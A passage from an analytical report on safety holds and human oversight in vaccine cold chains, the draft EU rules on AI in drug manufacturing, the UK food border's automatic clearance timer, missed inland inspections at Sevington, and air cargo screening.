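Two American incidents with Moderna's vaccine show what happens when a temperature alarm detects a real problem. On Sunday 17 January 2021, the distributor McKesson sent out vaccine shipments for Michigan, each with a temperature monitor. According to the monitors, the vaccine in 21 shipments had become too cold. The Michigan Department of Health and Human Services' *21 shipments of safe and effective COVID-19 vaccine impacted* (2021) reports that McKesson informed the state and began packing replacements while it looked for the cause. The local radio station WKZO reported that most of the replacements left on Monday night and the rest on Tuesday, while six further shipments were held back for checks.

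The number of affected doses was 8,900, not the 11,900 first reported, and none had spoiled. McKesson determined why the vaccine had become too cold and how low the temperature had gone, and WKZO reported that Moderna used these data to judge the doses viable. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told the state, which announced the decision on 1 February in the Michigan Department of Health and Human Services' *Moderna doses that had temperature excursion during shipment deemed viable* (2021).

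This was a reasonable false hold that lasted about two weeks. The devices correctly detected an excursion. As with the vials that stayed liquid at −2 °C in the previous section, a cold reading did not prove damage. That depended on how cold the vaccine had become, which a simple alarm light doesn't show, and the manufacturer had to explain what that temperature meant. Michigan soon had its replacements, but 8,900 good doses sat unused while vaccine was scarce everywhere.

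A veterans' hospital in Boston did lose its doses. A contractor's crew cleaning up after a burst pipe at the Jamaica Plain hospital accidentally disconnected a freezer, according to CBS News' *1,900 COVID vaccine doses ruined at Boston VA hospital*. The freezer's alarm should have sounded at an abnormal temperature, but it also failed, so the staff had no warning. When they discovered that the freezer had failed, they threw the doses away, and the hospital arranged for more.

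The reason the alarm failed is less clear. The hospital's spokesman told the Boston Globe that an investigation would look into it. Vincent Ng, the director of the Boston veterans' health system, told reporters that staff had "reactivated" the alarm and tested it several times but that the root cause was still unknown, according to Boston 25 News' *VA hospital chief*. The word "reactivated" suggests that the alarm was off, perhaps because someone had disabled it or because it had lost power along with the freezer. *VA Medical Facilities Took Steps to Safeguard Refrigerated Pharmaceuticals* (2022), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), later confirmed the loss. It also describes alerts that escalate to several people when a temperature leaves the recommended range.

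In Boston, nobody could tell a dead alarm from a healthy freezer, because both were silent. On the Panama shipment, silence itself triggered an alert, because the control tower was expecting readings. A freezer can work the same way. Suppose it sends a signal to a computer elsewhere every ten minutes, and the computer telephones someone if two signals in a row fail to arrive. Staff would then hear about an unplugged freezer within about twenty minutes, even if the alarm had also lost power. Alerting several people helps in case one of them misses the call. If each of three people has a 10% chance of missing it, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand, although the real figure will be worse on a holiday weekend, when they may all be away for the same reason.

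### The person who answers for a release

People, not a program, decided whether Michigan could use its doses. The EU's 2013 guidelines on good distribution practice for medicines also put a named person in charge of such decisions. Every wholesaler appoints a "responsible person", who looks after the quality system, the accuracy of records, staff training and recalls. This person makes the final decision on what happens to returned, rejected and recalled medicines, and must approve the return of any medicine to saleable stock. He or she may delegate these tasks but remains responsible for them. If a temperature excursion happens in transit, the distributor and the recipient should both be told, and they should consult the manufacturer where necessary, much as happened in the Michigan case.

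A wholesaler could therefore let software sort temperature records, but the responsible person would still answer for the result. A new EU working group is revising parts of the distribution rules. *European GMP Regulations* (Sabine Paris, 2026) lists the group's tasks, which concern inspections, serious breaches and falsified medicines, not AI.

The rules for factories are about to become much more specific. In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, opened a consultation on PIC/S's *Annex 22*, which would be the first annex on AI in the rules of good manufacturing practice (GMP). The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and the annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The European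 Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' group is drafting the annex, planned to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027.

Annex 22 would not cover Pfizer's shipping alarms. It applies to manufacturing, not transport, and only to models that have learned from data, not to hand-written rules.

### What the draft allows

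The draft covers "critical" uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Models in these uses must be static, so they don't keep learning during use, and deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. The draft rules out all other models for critical uses, and states that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". This exclusion applies even if a human reviews the output. Manufacturers may use generative models for non-critical work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

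A model that meets the conditions can have real authority. One of the draft's examples is a model that sorts products into "accept" and "reject", and the draft does not require a person to confirm each decision. The manufacturer must set the pass marks before testing begins, keep the test data away from the people who build the model, and show that the model performs at least as well as the process it replaces.

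The last condition is hard to meet. If human inspectors miss 2% of faulty vials, a model would have to catch every one of 149 faulty test vials before the manufacturer could be 95% confident that it misses no more than they do, because 0.98 to the power of 149 is just under 0.05. If the inspectors miss only 0.1%, the number rises to 2,995. The manufacturer would also need to know its inspectors' error rate. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) observes that most organisations have never measured it.

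Under the draft, manufacturers should also consider having a model output "undecided" when its confidence is very low, which is the reject option from the first section. They must regularly check that the inputs still resemble those the model is meant for, which could catch the novel cases that a confidence threshold misses.

A manufacturer may test a model less thoroughly if the model only advises a person who makes the decision. The manufacturer must then write down that person's responsibilities, monitor their training and consistency "like any other manual process", and keep records. Someone may have to check every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the model has been tested. Bhandari thinks the requirements for human review are harder to meet than those for testing, because most teams have much more practice in testing software than in showing that a person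 reviews consistently.

He gives an example from a client whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations, which are departures from normal procedure in a factory. The quality team approved each rating, and each one looked reasonable. Later, a periodic review compared the ratings by site and found that those from one site were always medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. It relied on words from its training data, such as "sterile", and rated deviations without them low or medium, even though some should have been rated high.

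This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the mechanism is easy to believe. The first section's d, the share of bad cases that review catches, was close to zero for this kind of error, even though the reviewers may have been diligent. More reviewers would not have helped, because each would have seen one plausible rating at a time. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

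### The dispute over generative models

Companies object mainly to the ban on a whole technology. Paris reports that many commenters want the rules to depend on how critical a use is and what controls surround it, not on the type of model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already leans that way. Drapeau describes its draft guidance of January 2025 as assessing whether a model is credible for a defined use. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter holding a manufacturer responsible for using AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

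Drapeau also argues that people, like AI, give different answers to the same question on different days, and that drug makers manage this by training them, monitoring them and making a named person accountable. He would handle AI the same way, qualifying a specific person to use one version of a system for one task, and reassessing whenever the person, version or task changes.

The comparison with people is limited, for reasons Drapeau himself acknowledges. A company that buys a language model cannot show that its test cases were absent from the training data, so a good score may reflect memorization. The probability a model assigns to its words is not the probability that they are true, which makes an "undecided" flag unreliable. The supplier may change the model without the company noticing. A reviewer sees only the finished text, and a wrong text can be as fluent as a right one. These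 points support the exclusion better than the draft does, since the draft's only stated reason is that such models may give different answers to the same input.

EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) lists questions that regulators set for an expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The regulators ask how reliably guardrails, meaning controls placed around a model, can prevent or catch hallucinations and fabricated data. They also ask how a case would reach a person in time when a guardrail fails, and whether guardrails keep working after the model changes. They are especially concerned about uses where faults are hard to detect and the harm to a patient could be great, and they ask whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

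EMA has not settled on an answer. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, said in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters would decide whether to judge a model by its impact and the available safeguards instead of by whether it is deterministic.

The companies have a point about determinism. A deterministic model gives the same answer to the same case every time, which makes tests repeatable, but that answer can still be wrong. Such a model could have consistently underrated the packaging site's deviations. An operator can also make a language model's answers largely repeatable by setting it always to choose its most probable next word, but this fixes none of the other problems on Drapeau's list. A rule based on impact would be better targeted but harder to apply. A manufacturer would have to show that its reviewers catch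 the model's errors, and the quality team in Bhandari's example would have seen no reason to doubt that they did.

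## The UK food border, where undecided cases were cleared automatically

At British ports, software called the timed-out decision contingency feature (TODCOF) usually let in a lorry of European ham if nobody made a decision about it by a set time. By contrast, clinic staff who heard nothing about a shipment of Pfizer's vaccine had to keep it and wait. TODCOF is a timer attached to a set of rules. It is not an AI agent and does not learn from the cases it handles. In January 2025, it could still clear German animal products for six days after the government banned them because of foot-and-mouth disease.

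### How the timer worked

After leaving the EU, Britain had to build its own checks on European food, which it introduced in January and April 2024 under a plan called the Border Target Operating Model. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) sorts goods into low, medium and high risk by product and country of origin, and sets inspection rates to match. An importer describes each consignment in IPAFFS, the government's import notification system, and a program called the risk engine recommends whether to inspect it. Port health officers, who work for local authorities, are supposed to check the health certificate and other documents, then clear the goods or call them in to a border control post.

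The official description of TODCOF adds a trigger time shortly before the goods arrive. In its worked example, a lorry is due at 6 pm and the trigger is at 5.30 pm. The feature changes the outcome for only one kind of case:

| Position at 5.30 pm | Without TODCOF | With TODCOF |
|---|---|---|
| An officer has decided | The decision stands | The decision stands |
| Undecided, and the engine selected the lorry | Inspection | Inspection |
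| Undecided, and the engine did not select the lorry | Inspection | Cleared, with nobody having checked the documents |

The Financial Times made this public on 7 February 2024, a week after the first checks began. The newspaper had found the documents on Portsmouth City Council's website, according to the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade's *Some BTOM checks to be bypassed if ports overwhelmed*. When the system cleared a consignment automatically, it would record that a documentary check had "not been undertaken" but that the goods were "cleared for entry".

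At the start, Defra excluded high-risk goods and anything the engine had selected for inspection from automatic clearance. Medium-risk goods were to qualify only from April to September 2024, but that limit does not seem to have held. *UK-EU trade*, a September 2025 report by MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, still describes the feature as covering medium-risk animal products from the EU. It adds that low-risk goods from any country could also clear automatically once a post had reached its inspection capacity.

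### Why silence meant release

The border control posts had room to inspect about 1% of consignments, but officers were supposed to check the documents of every medium- and high-risk one. Suppose a post handles 1,000 medium-risk consignments a day and can inspect only the ten that the engine selects. One day the post is short-staffed, and officers leave 100 sets of documents unread. About one of those consignments will already be among the ten selected. If the other 99 also have to be inspected, the post will have 109 consignments to inspect and room for ten. Even ten unread sets would nearly double the number of inspections.

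Calling in every undecided lorry therefore turns a modest shortage of desk time into a severe shortage of inspection bays, and chilled food spoils in the queue. With the timer, the post inspects its ten lorries and the other 99 drive on, which an official would understandably prefer. But officers also use the document check to spot unselected lorries that need inspecting, so those 99 lose their only human check.

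The post could instead have called in a random sample of the lorries whose documents had not been read, as many as it had room for, so that no importer could count on getting through unchecked. Officers could also have read the documents the next morning. Laura Williams, a customs specialist at the Chartered Institute, suggested in 2024 that Defra might consider checks after delivery. Such checks would often come too late to stop the goods, but they would show how many of the unread consignments had problems.

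How often the timer clears a case depends on how long officers have to decide. Portsmouth City Council's *Port Health Authority* page requires at least 24 hours' notice for goods on a container ship but only six for goods on a ferry. If the timer triggers half an hour before arrival, officers may have only five and a half hours to decide on a ferry load, while also dealing with everything else on the boat.

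The importer or its agent also declares the arrival time that the system uses to calculate the trigger. SCPHA, the port health authority for Felixstowe and Harwich, complained in *Crucial guidance to help agents with the BTOM update* (2024) of a "high volume" of entries with the wrong time. If an agent enters 4 pm for a ferry that docks at 6 pm, the trigger moves from 5.30 to 3.30 and the officers lose two hours. The authority was worried about delays to its service and did not accuse anyone of doing this on purpose. Still, the people under inspection should not be able to shorten the inspectors' deadline, even by accident. The software could take arrival times from the ferry companies' published timetables instead.

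Staff shortages made the problem worse. The committee received evidence that Felixstowe had seven official veterinarians in post and nine vacancies. Dover's port health authority told the MPs that Defra had underestimated the number of checks needed on the Channel routes because it relied on flawed assumptions instead of established traffic data. The committee also heard that the level of checking varied between ports according to their capacity, although it was supposed to depend on risk.

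### The German outbreak

On Friday 10 January 2025, Germany confirmed a case of foot-and-mouth disease in Brandenburg. The virus infects cattle, sheep and pigs, and meat and dairy products can carry it. Helen Buckingham, a food import consultant who used to run port health services at Felixstowe and Harwich, told the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee on 4 February that Britain's 2001 outbreak cost £8 billion (*Oral evidence*, 2025).

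Defra reacted the same day. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Minister for Biosecurity regarding biosecurity at the border* (2025), a summary of a letter from the biosecurity minister, Baroness Hayman, reports that port health authorities received an order at 5.42 pm suspending the imports, and that businesses had heard by 9 pm. The ban covered products from susceptible animals unless they had undergone an accepted treatment against the virus.

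The risk engine could not apply a ban in that form. It needed commodity codes, the numbers that identify types of product in trade records, and nobody had a list of the ones affected. Officials went through thousands of codes and by 16 January had found more than 1,100 that the ban covered. They then updated IPAFFS within six hours, including tests to check that such a large change would not disrupt the system. The sorting had taken six days, so the software work was only about 4% of the delay.

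Meanwhile, the timer kept running. An officer who noticed a German consignment could hold it by hand, but if nobody did so before the trigger and the engine had not selected it, it cleared. In *Environment, Food & Rural Affairs Committee Inquiry into Animal & Plant Health*, a letter from the UK's Chief Veterinary Officer and the head of its animal health agency, Middlemiss and Stewart (2025) maintain that from 10 January officers checked the documents of all goods within the ban, identifying them by country and commodity code. Yet Defra did not finish its list of codes until 16 January, so for six days officers must have had to work out much of the list themselves. Guidance had been issued by 12 January, but Buckingham said that it had not come quickly enough for the people at the border posts.

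A cruder rule would have been faster. In principle, officials could have turned off automatic clearance for everything from Germany on the first evening, then spent the six days deciding which goods to exempt. Officers would have had to read documents for many harmless German products, and some lorries would have waited, but these are small drawbacks during an outbreak. Letting goods clear automatically until somebody adds them to a list exposes the country to risk from products under every code that nobody has reached yet.

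In the next outbreaks, Defra disabled automatic clearance on the day it imposed restrictions on Hungary, Slovakia and Austria. Within four hours of Hungary confirming a case on 7 March, officials told port health authorities to hold the goods. They updated IPAFFS that day with the list they had compiled for Germany, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Minister for Biosecurity* (2025), which covers another of Hayman's letters. The committee took the faster response to the Hungarian and Slovakian outbreaks as a sign that Defra was learning.

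The German outbreak had left a ready-made list of codes, and Defra began preparing lists for the five diseases it considered the greatest risks. These should work well for those five, but at the February hearing Buckingham mentioned at least nine current threats to animal health, from African swine fever to a beetle that attacks bees. For a disease without a list, officials would have to sort codes again, unless somebody first turned off automatic clearance for the whole country. Lucy Manzano, head of port health at Dover, told the committee that the new systems had also been unable to pick out goods from a restricted area when a disease restriction covered only part of a country.

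The Chief Veterinary Officer told the MPs she had learned that she needed a team that could update the system at any hour, as soon as she gave instructions. Such a team would help with the last six hours, but it would help with the six days only if it also included people who knew which products could carry which disease.

### How many consignments got through

Defra at first denied that there had been a gap. On 13 February, Defra's *Inaccurate reporting on foot and mouth disease controls* (2025) rejected press reports that controls on commercial imports had taken six or seven days to come into effect. A spokesperson said that "robust biosecurity controls" had superseded automatic clearance. Hayman's letter of 24 February went further, stating, according to Beyond the Vote's summary, that TODCOF did not operate for foot-and-mouth disease and that every affected code was set to 100% inspection.

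That may describe the settings after 16 January, but it can't describe the six days before. In March, Hayman argued that the manual holds had been the main control and that a late update to IPAFFS did not mean late controls. She reported that officers had identified a non-compliant pork consignment from 12 January and sent it for destruction. On 2 May, Middlemiss and Stewart disclosed that three consignments had cleared automatically when officers should have detained them. Port health authorities had referred all three to inland councils to stop the goods circulating more widely.

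Defra did impose the ban and order manual holds on the first day, as it said, but the press correctly reported that the software went on clearing banned goods. The automatic release was running alongside the manual holds, so goods were cleared whenever an officer didn't act in time. Defra left this out of its February statements.

Three is a minimum because the figure came from most, but not all, port health authorities. Border posts and councils hold the records of non-compliant goods, not Defra, which seems to have gathered the figure late. The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records the hearing on 6 May, where the chair referred to an urgent request for information sent round on 25 April. He asked whether the request would have been sent without the committee's inquiry, and Hayman said she could not necessarily answer that. She apologized for her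 department's slow replies to the MPs, who had first asked for the number on 11 February.

They never got a full figure. On 6 June, Hayman wrote that no reliable figure was possible. Beyond the Vote quotes her explanation that some apparent automatic clearances may have been goods that importers had notified before the ban and then never sent, without cancelling the entries. IPAFFS could therefore show a consignment as cleared even if no lorry had arrived.

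This weakness came as much from automatic release as from record-keeping. When a timer releases a consignment, no officer has seen its documents or can be asked about them later, so authorities who need to find it afterwards have only the importer's own entry to go on. Buckingham told the committee that inland authorities had called her about German whey turning up after the ban. Defra replied that nobody had reported any whey to it, and Hayman said in May that she understood there was no evidence that it had happened. Neither side could settle the matter from the records.

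The committee concluded that only luck had saved Britain from a possible outbreak, which may overstate how close Britain came to one. Suppose that 200 German consignments cleared without anyone reading their documents, and that each had a one-in-a-million chance of starting an outbreak. Britain would then have had a 99.98% chance of escaping one, so its escape is weak evidence that the controls worked. But if an outbreak would have cost £8 billion, the expected loss from letting those 200 through would still have been £1.6 million, compared with £4,000 to read their documents at £20 each.

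### Contingency or routine

Ministers defended TODCOF as an emergency measure. In her February letter, which the committee quotes, Hayman called it "a contingency measure that the public would expect" of a government digital service. She added that officials could configure it so that the goods of greatest concern did not clear automatically. This defence has some merit. A border that stops working whenever a few officers are off sick is also unsafe, because it creates strong pressure to let everything through, and improvised exemptions are likely to be worse than planned ones.

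The people who worked with the feature said its use was more routine. Buckingham told the MPs that it had "largely been the default position", so carefully chosen inspection rates had little effect. Manzano said that food could bypass controls completely, without anyone looking at the documents, and that the importer still had to pay. A freight trade group had anticipated this in 2024, comparing such a charge to paying for a car wash that was too busy to take you.

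Who was right depends on how often the timer cleared goods, and neither Defra nor its critics gave a figure. The witnesses had direct experience of the border, but they also wanted more money for port health, and Dover's funding was under negotiation. Defra had the data, but also an interest in a reassuring answer. An approximate figure should have been easy to produce, since the system was designed to record each consignment that cleared without a documentary check. Some of those goods never travelled, as Hayman pointed out, but the total would have set an upper limit.

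Official assessments of the wider border plan also differed. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found in 2024 that phasing in the controls had increased the biosecurity risk. The Food Standards Agency judged that the plan had improved its ability to manage risks from European food. But it found that poor data prevented accurate reporting of how many checks took place, which makes its judgement harder to rely on.

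Clearing undecided lorries automatically also weakens the incentive to fix a staff shortage. If those lorries had to come in for inspection, a port with too few officers would soon face queues, complaints from hauliers and pressure from the minister's office. With automatic clearance, traffic keeps moving and importers still pay their fees, so the shortage shows up only in the records of unread documents, which Defra did not publish.

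### Declaring goods as low risk

The rule that exempted high-risk goods from the timer relied on importers to describe their goods truthfully. The risk engine works from the importer's declaration, while an officer can check that declaration against the health certificate. If the timer clears the goods first, nobody makes that check, and a smuggler only has to declare a valid code, which the engine will accept even if it doesn't match the goods.

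Port health authorities and the National Pig Association told the committee that some importers did this by declaring goods as low risk shortly before or after arrival, and the goods then cleared automatically. A late entry leaves officers the least time to question it. A simple remedy would be to cancel automatic clearance whenever somebody files or changes a declaration late, so that officers check late entries. The two food crime units, one for England, Wales and Northern Ireland and one for Scotland, also warned that the new arrangements gave importers a reason to misdeclare, because doing so meant faster clearance and a lower chance of official checks.

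At an inspection rate of 1%, an importer who sends 50 lorries with false declarations has about a 60% chance that officers will open none of them. If officers also read the documents, the chance that all 50 get through is practically zero, even if they spot only half of the false declarations. The document check, which TODCOF removes, therefore deters far more cheating than the inspections do.

Buckingham worried that even an honest trader whose goods the timer always cleared without review might be tempted to put "a bit of dodgy stuff at the back". She admitted that she was speculating and did not know whether anyone was counting such cases. Industry groups told the MPs that compliance was high. The evidence shows that some people used the loophole, but not how many. Some lorries that the engine selected were told to attend inspection but did not turn up, which required no false declaration.

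### The government's response and the feature in 2026

The committee asked Defra to publish a review by January 2026 showing how often automatic clearance was used and why, and to publish inspection rates for every port each quarter. The government replied on 19 November 2025. According to Beyond the Vote's *4th Special Report* (2025), the government accepted the request for quarterly rates only in part, because traders might switch to ports with fewer inspections. It promised better data and analysis, and said that a dedicated digital team could now update IPAFFS at any time of year. It refused to give local authorities wider access to the system, citing data protection and commercial sensitivity, although inland councils had been asked to deal with the three German consignments.

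The fear that traders would switch ports is a reasonable ground for withholding current figures on each port, but a poor one for withholding an old national total. Importers can already see which of their own lorries clear without a check, and a large firm that uses several ports can compare the ports. Secrecy about past totals mostly affects MPs, farmers and the public, who don't have this information. The committee suspected that Defra was really trying to avoid drawing attention to missed targets.

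Automatic clearance was still in use at the end of 2025. On 2 December, the Defra minister Angela Eagle (2025) stated in *Food*, a written answer to Parliament, that it applied to goods in "lower-risk categories" and had a "minimal" effect on the enforcement of biosecurity controls. Her answer depends on the declared category being true, which it was not for the misdeclared goods, and on the rules being up to date, which they were not for the German goods.

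Ministers do not appear to have announced since then that they have withdrawn or changed the feature. A trade agreement may make much of it unnecessary. Britain and the EU agreed in principle in early November 2026 to remove most of the post-Brexit food checks (Grylls 2026, *Brexit checks headed for scrapheap but big questions remain*) and concluded the deal on 20 November (Grylls 2026, *Concerns raised over food safety in new UK-EU pact*). Under the European Commission's draft *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom*, most food, animals and plants would move between the two under the same requirements as within the EU. Officers would then have far fewer documents to read and would seldom run out of time.

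The agreement does not bind either side until both have completed their legal procedures. In April the government was aiming for a mid-2027 start, according to Beyond the Vote's *5th Special Report* (2026), but EconoTimes' *UK-EU Food Trade Plan Would Cut Checks; Start Date Unsettled* (2026) cites a Guardian report that it might start in the first quarter of 2028. Low-risk goods from outside the EU, which the timer also covered, would still need border checks once the agreement takes effect.

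## Lorries told to stop for inspection that never arrived

At Dover, a lorry can avoid inspection even after the system has correctly selected it. Officers open the goods at a border control post 22 miles inland, at Sevington near Ashford. Drivers are told to go there, but no barrier stops them from driving straight to the warehouse instead. In November 2025, 18% of the animal-product consignments selected for inspection never turned up.

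The risk engine and the port health officers described in the previous section select these lorries. Neither is an AI agent, and their selections may have been sound. The weakness is in enforcing the hold, the last of a gate's four parts.

### An instruction to the driver

Hauliers use an online service to find out whether they have to stop. The government's guidance, *Sevington border control post (BCP)*, tells them to check it again before they reach the port. Screens on the ferry also show where to go. Importers whose hauliers don't use the service get a text and an email two hours before the lorry is due. Once a lorry is inside the Sevington site, it cannot leave until exit staff have seen a card showing that its checks are complete. This is a good control, but it applies only to drivers who chose to come.

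Drivers have reasons to skip the inspection. The importer pays a fee for it, the driver waits while staff unload the goods, and a suspect consignment may stay behind for laboratory tests. MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee found in September 2025 that a driver who skipped the inspection ran very little risk of enforcement, according to the Fresh Produce Consortium's *‘Drive-bys’ of disease-risk illegal meat and plant products avoiding border checks revealed* (2026). The MPs also warned that a driver could unload part of the cargo on the way and present only the rest for inspection.

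When officers find illegal meat in a spot check at Dover, however, they seize it immediately and do not let it travel inland, Dover District Council said in reply to a freedom of information request. The hold on commercial consignments that still need checking is voluntary. The council said that those that go to Sevington "freely present" themselves.

An inland post has a practical advantage, since lorries queuing for inspection at the port could block it. Ashford's *Port Health News Letter* cites the British Ports Association's support for inland sites on these grounds. It adds that vehicles must carry seals, so the tax and customs authority HMRC will know if a lorry misses the post. However, this does not bring the lorry back for inspection. The newsletter also counts it as an advantage that both customs and health checks happen on one site, but that would end if HMRC moves its customs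 checks away from Sevington from early 2027, as it plans to do according to Transport Online's *Britse douanecontroles bij Sevington en Holyhead verhuizen naar verwachting begin 2027* (2026).

### How many did not attend

The attendance figures in the first three rows below come from the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Correspondence from Defra regarding Sevington Non-Attendance Data* (published March 2026), as reported in Farmers Weekly's *Border control ‘drive-bys’ pose threat to UK livestock*. The last row comes from a later written answer, UK Parliament's *Animal Products* (2026). Defra calls the missing consignments "drive-bys".

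| Period | Did not attend | What Defra counted |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 40% | Selected consignments of animal products (provisional) |
| August 2025 | 8% | Selected consignments of animal products |
| November 2025 | 18% | Selected consignments of animal products |
| December 2025 to April 2026 | 28.3% | Listed vehicles carrying animal products or high-risk food of other origin |

Defra supplied only three sample months because Ashford Port Health Authority's records have gaps. The MPs never saw the raw data. They published Defra's summary unchanged, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence to Ashford Port Health Authority relating to non-attendance of commercial consignments* (2026). Defra regards the 2025 figures as more robust than the 2024 figure, which dates from the early stages of the new controls.

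Paul Kissack, Defra's most senior official, told the committee on 3 March 2026 that non-attendance was improving, according to the UK Parliament transcript. Committee member Josh Newbury objected that the rate for animal products had gone back up. Kissack replied that monthly figures presumably fluctuate and that he thought the trend was downward. Both were right, since the rate had fallen from 40% and then risen from 8%, but three months of figures can't establish a trend.

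Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise, though. Ashford Port Health inspected more than 14,000 consignments of meat and dairy between January and April 2025, or about 3,500 a month. Consignments on the same lorry arrive or go missing together, so they are not independent observations. Even if a month's figures were worth only 350 independent observations, a jump from 8% to 18% would be about four times the standard error. Either drivers behaved differently in November or somebody recorded their behaviour differently.

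The 28.3% figure is a share of vehicles, and a lorry often carries several consignments. It looks worse again, but it can't be compared directly with a share of consignments. For example, if nine lorries with one selected consignment each attend and a tenth with ten does not, 10% of the vehicles and 53% of the consignments are missing. The figure also covers more kinds of food.

Some of the missing vehicles have an innocent explanation. Defra points out that the goods may never have left the continent, or may have travelled under another registration number or entered the country elsewhere. Anthony Baldock, the Ashford director responsible for port health, told New Food that the MPs' figures were "somewhat misleading", and that IPAFFS had given importers incorrect information. Checking Sevington's list against ferry companies' records of the lorries they carried would at least rule out those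 that never sailed.

### After a lorry fails to arrive

In November 2024, 40% of selected consignments did not attend. On 5 November, the Defra minister Daniel Zeichner told Parliament that there were "robust provisions" for contacting whoever was responsible for a missing load, and that officials would refer goods for inland checks if they could not go to the post, according to Parallel Parliament's *Inland Border Facilities* (2024). He declined to publish attendance data then and again four months later, when he stressed that nobody could legally sell or use the goods until Sevington had cleared them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Food and Livestock* (2025).

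That hold is legally binding and should restrain a supermarket with a reputation to lose, but it has much less effect on a trader who already intends to break the law.

When a lorry does not attend, Ashford alerts the local authority at its destination and records the reason for the absence. Baldock says that further action by the local authority "is always taken". Kissack also told the MPs that a lorry that does not attend may still be checked. But when Newbury asked how well the follow-up worked, Emma Bourne, the Defra director general responsible for the border, answered, "We do not have that information at present." She also could not say how many people had been prosecuted for illegal meat imports, and the chair said that the committee had heard of no prosecutions.

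Without information on outcomes, nobody outside Ashford can tell whether a council officer opened the lorry that afternoon or left a voicemail after the meat had been sold. The one encouraging result comes from a pilot, for plant products only, in which officials chased up drivers. The committee's chair, Alistair Carmichael, said that non-attendance fell and more checks took place, and complained that Defra had not extended the pilot to meat and dairy.

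The committee wrote to Kissack again on 24 March, calling the border data "inadequate" and requesting a progress update in six months (Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Work of the Department* (2026)). Kissack accepted in his reply of 13 April that non-attendance was serious, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Paul Kissack, Permanent Secretary, Defra following the evidence session* (2026). He explained that Defra had no records of prosecutions because local authorities bring them, and announced an illegal imports project with extra money for Dover. The money may well help with meat hidden in vans, but it does little about commercial lorries that drive past Sevington.

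Ashford, which had received no comparable funding, defended its record in a letter of 1 April. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Ashford Borough Council Corporate Director for Port Health* (2026), Baldock credited "AI-enabled automation" with transforming Ashford's checks and targeting. The automation he meant had no power over the lorries, so even with better targeting it could not make a selected driver leave the motorway for inspection.

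### "Do not load" messages

In air cargo, officials assess the data before takeoff. The American scheme, described in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Enhanced Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS)* (2025), began after terrorists sent explosives disguised as printers to Chicago in October 2010. The parcels travelled on several flights before intelligence agencies found them. At the time, an airline on a long route could send its cargo data as late as four hours before landing, when a bomb could already be in the air.

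Now the airline, or a forwarder acting for it, must file the data before anyone loads the box. Since 2018 the data have included the sender, recipient, description, quantity, weight and waybill number. Targeting software compares them with law enforcement and intelligence records, and a joint team from the customs agency and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses the results to pick out risky shipments. SAS Cargo's *ACAS Compliance* lists four possible replies, from "assessment complete" to "do not load". They match those of ICS2, the European scheme that vetted the box from Shanghai in the first section. The American agency requests more information if the data are too vague to assess. If it requests screening, only a company that TSA recognizes may do it, and that company must report the method it used. After a "do not load" message, whoever has the box keeps it off the aircraft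 and follows police directions.

A filer that ignores these duties risks financial penalties. Twelve countries were not ready when the EU's air cargo rules took effect in March 2023, according to Engineering News' *IATA warns of consequences of incomplete application of new EU air cargo*, so at first the protection depended partly on where a package was going. Britain has its own scheme, which also issues "do not load" messages, according to the airline association IATA. Britain therefore has much more control over a parcel arriving by air than over a lorry carrying pork.

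Airlines add their own barriers. If one parcel in a grouped shipment lacks EU approval, Korean Air withholds the entire shipment. Express and e-commerce companies that file their own data must obtain approval before they hand over the cargo. Withholding whole shipments can delay parcels that have no problem themselves. If 200 parcels travel together and each has a 0.5% chance of a query, the group has a 63% chance of a delay. But it also gives the forwarder a strong reason to file accurate data.

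Air cargo differs from Sevington mainly in that a box stays in the shed if nobody loads it, while a lorry keeps going if its driver ignores a message. An airline also has more reason to comply, because disobeying "do not load" endangers its own crew and aircraft. A haulier who skips an inspection saves time and leaves the risk to farmers. A count of boxes that flew against instructions would be better evidence than these arguments from incentives, because staff can also load a box by mistake.

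### The fires of July 2024

Even a firm hold stops only the boxes someone has selected. In July 2024, incendiary devices in cargo caused fires at several air cargo facilities in Europe. U.S. Customs and Border Protection considers the fires probable attacks, although investigators were still looking into who was responsible when the agency published its rule in November 2025. If a device had ignited in flight, it could have destroyed the aircraft.

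Data screening works by finding something odd about the people or places behind a parcel. The bombers of 2010 addressed their printers to synagogues in the names of historical figures, which comparing senders and recipients might have caught. After the July fires, the agency recommended in August 2024 that filers supply more data of this kind, then required it from November 2025. Filers must now give the recipient's email address and phone number, the place where the sender packed the goods or handed them over, and the party who will physically receive them. A phone number can link a stranger to a known suspect, and a packing address can reveal that goods sent in a well-known company's name came from somewhere else.

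None of this shows what is in the box. Someone with no record who declares an ordinary item and gives a working phone number may look like any other customer. A filer who can't verify a customer's information is legally required only to pass on what it reasonably believes to be true. X-rays and other physical checks can find things that don't show up in the data, but the stricter checks are used mainly on boxes whose data already look suspicious.

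The schemes also have gaps. ICS2 assesses goods entering the EU, so it does not cover a parcel sent from one member state to another. Because the fires broke out on the ground, a message that kept those parcels off an aircraft would not by itself have protected the people working around them.

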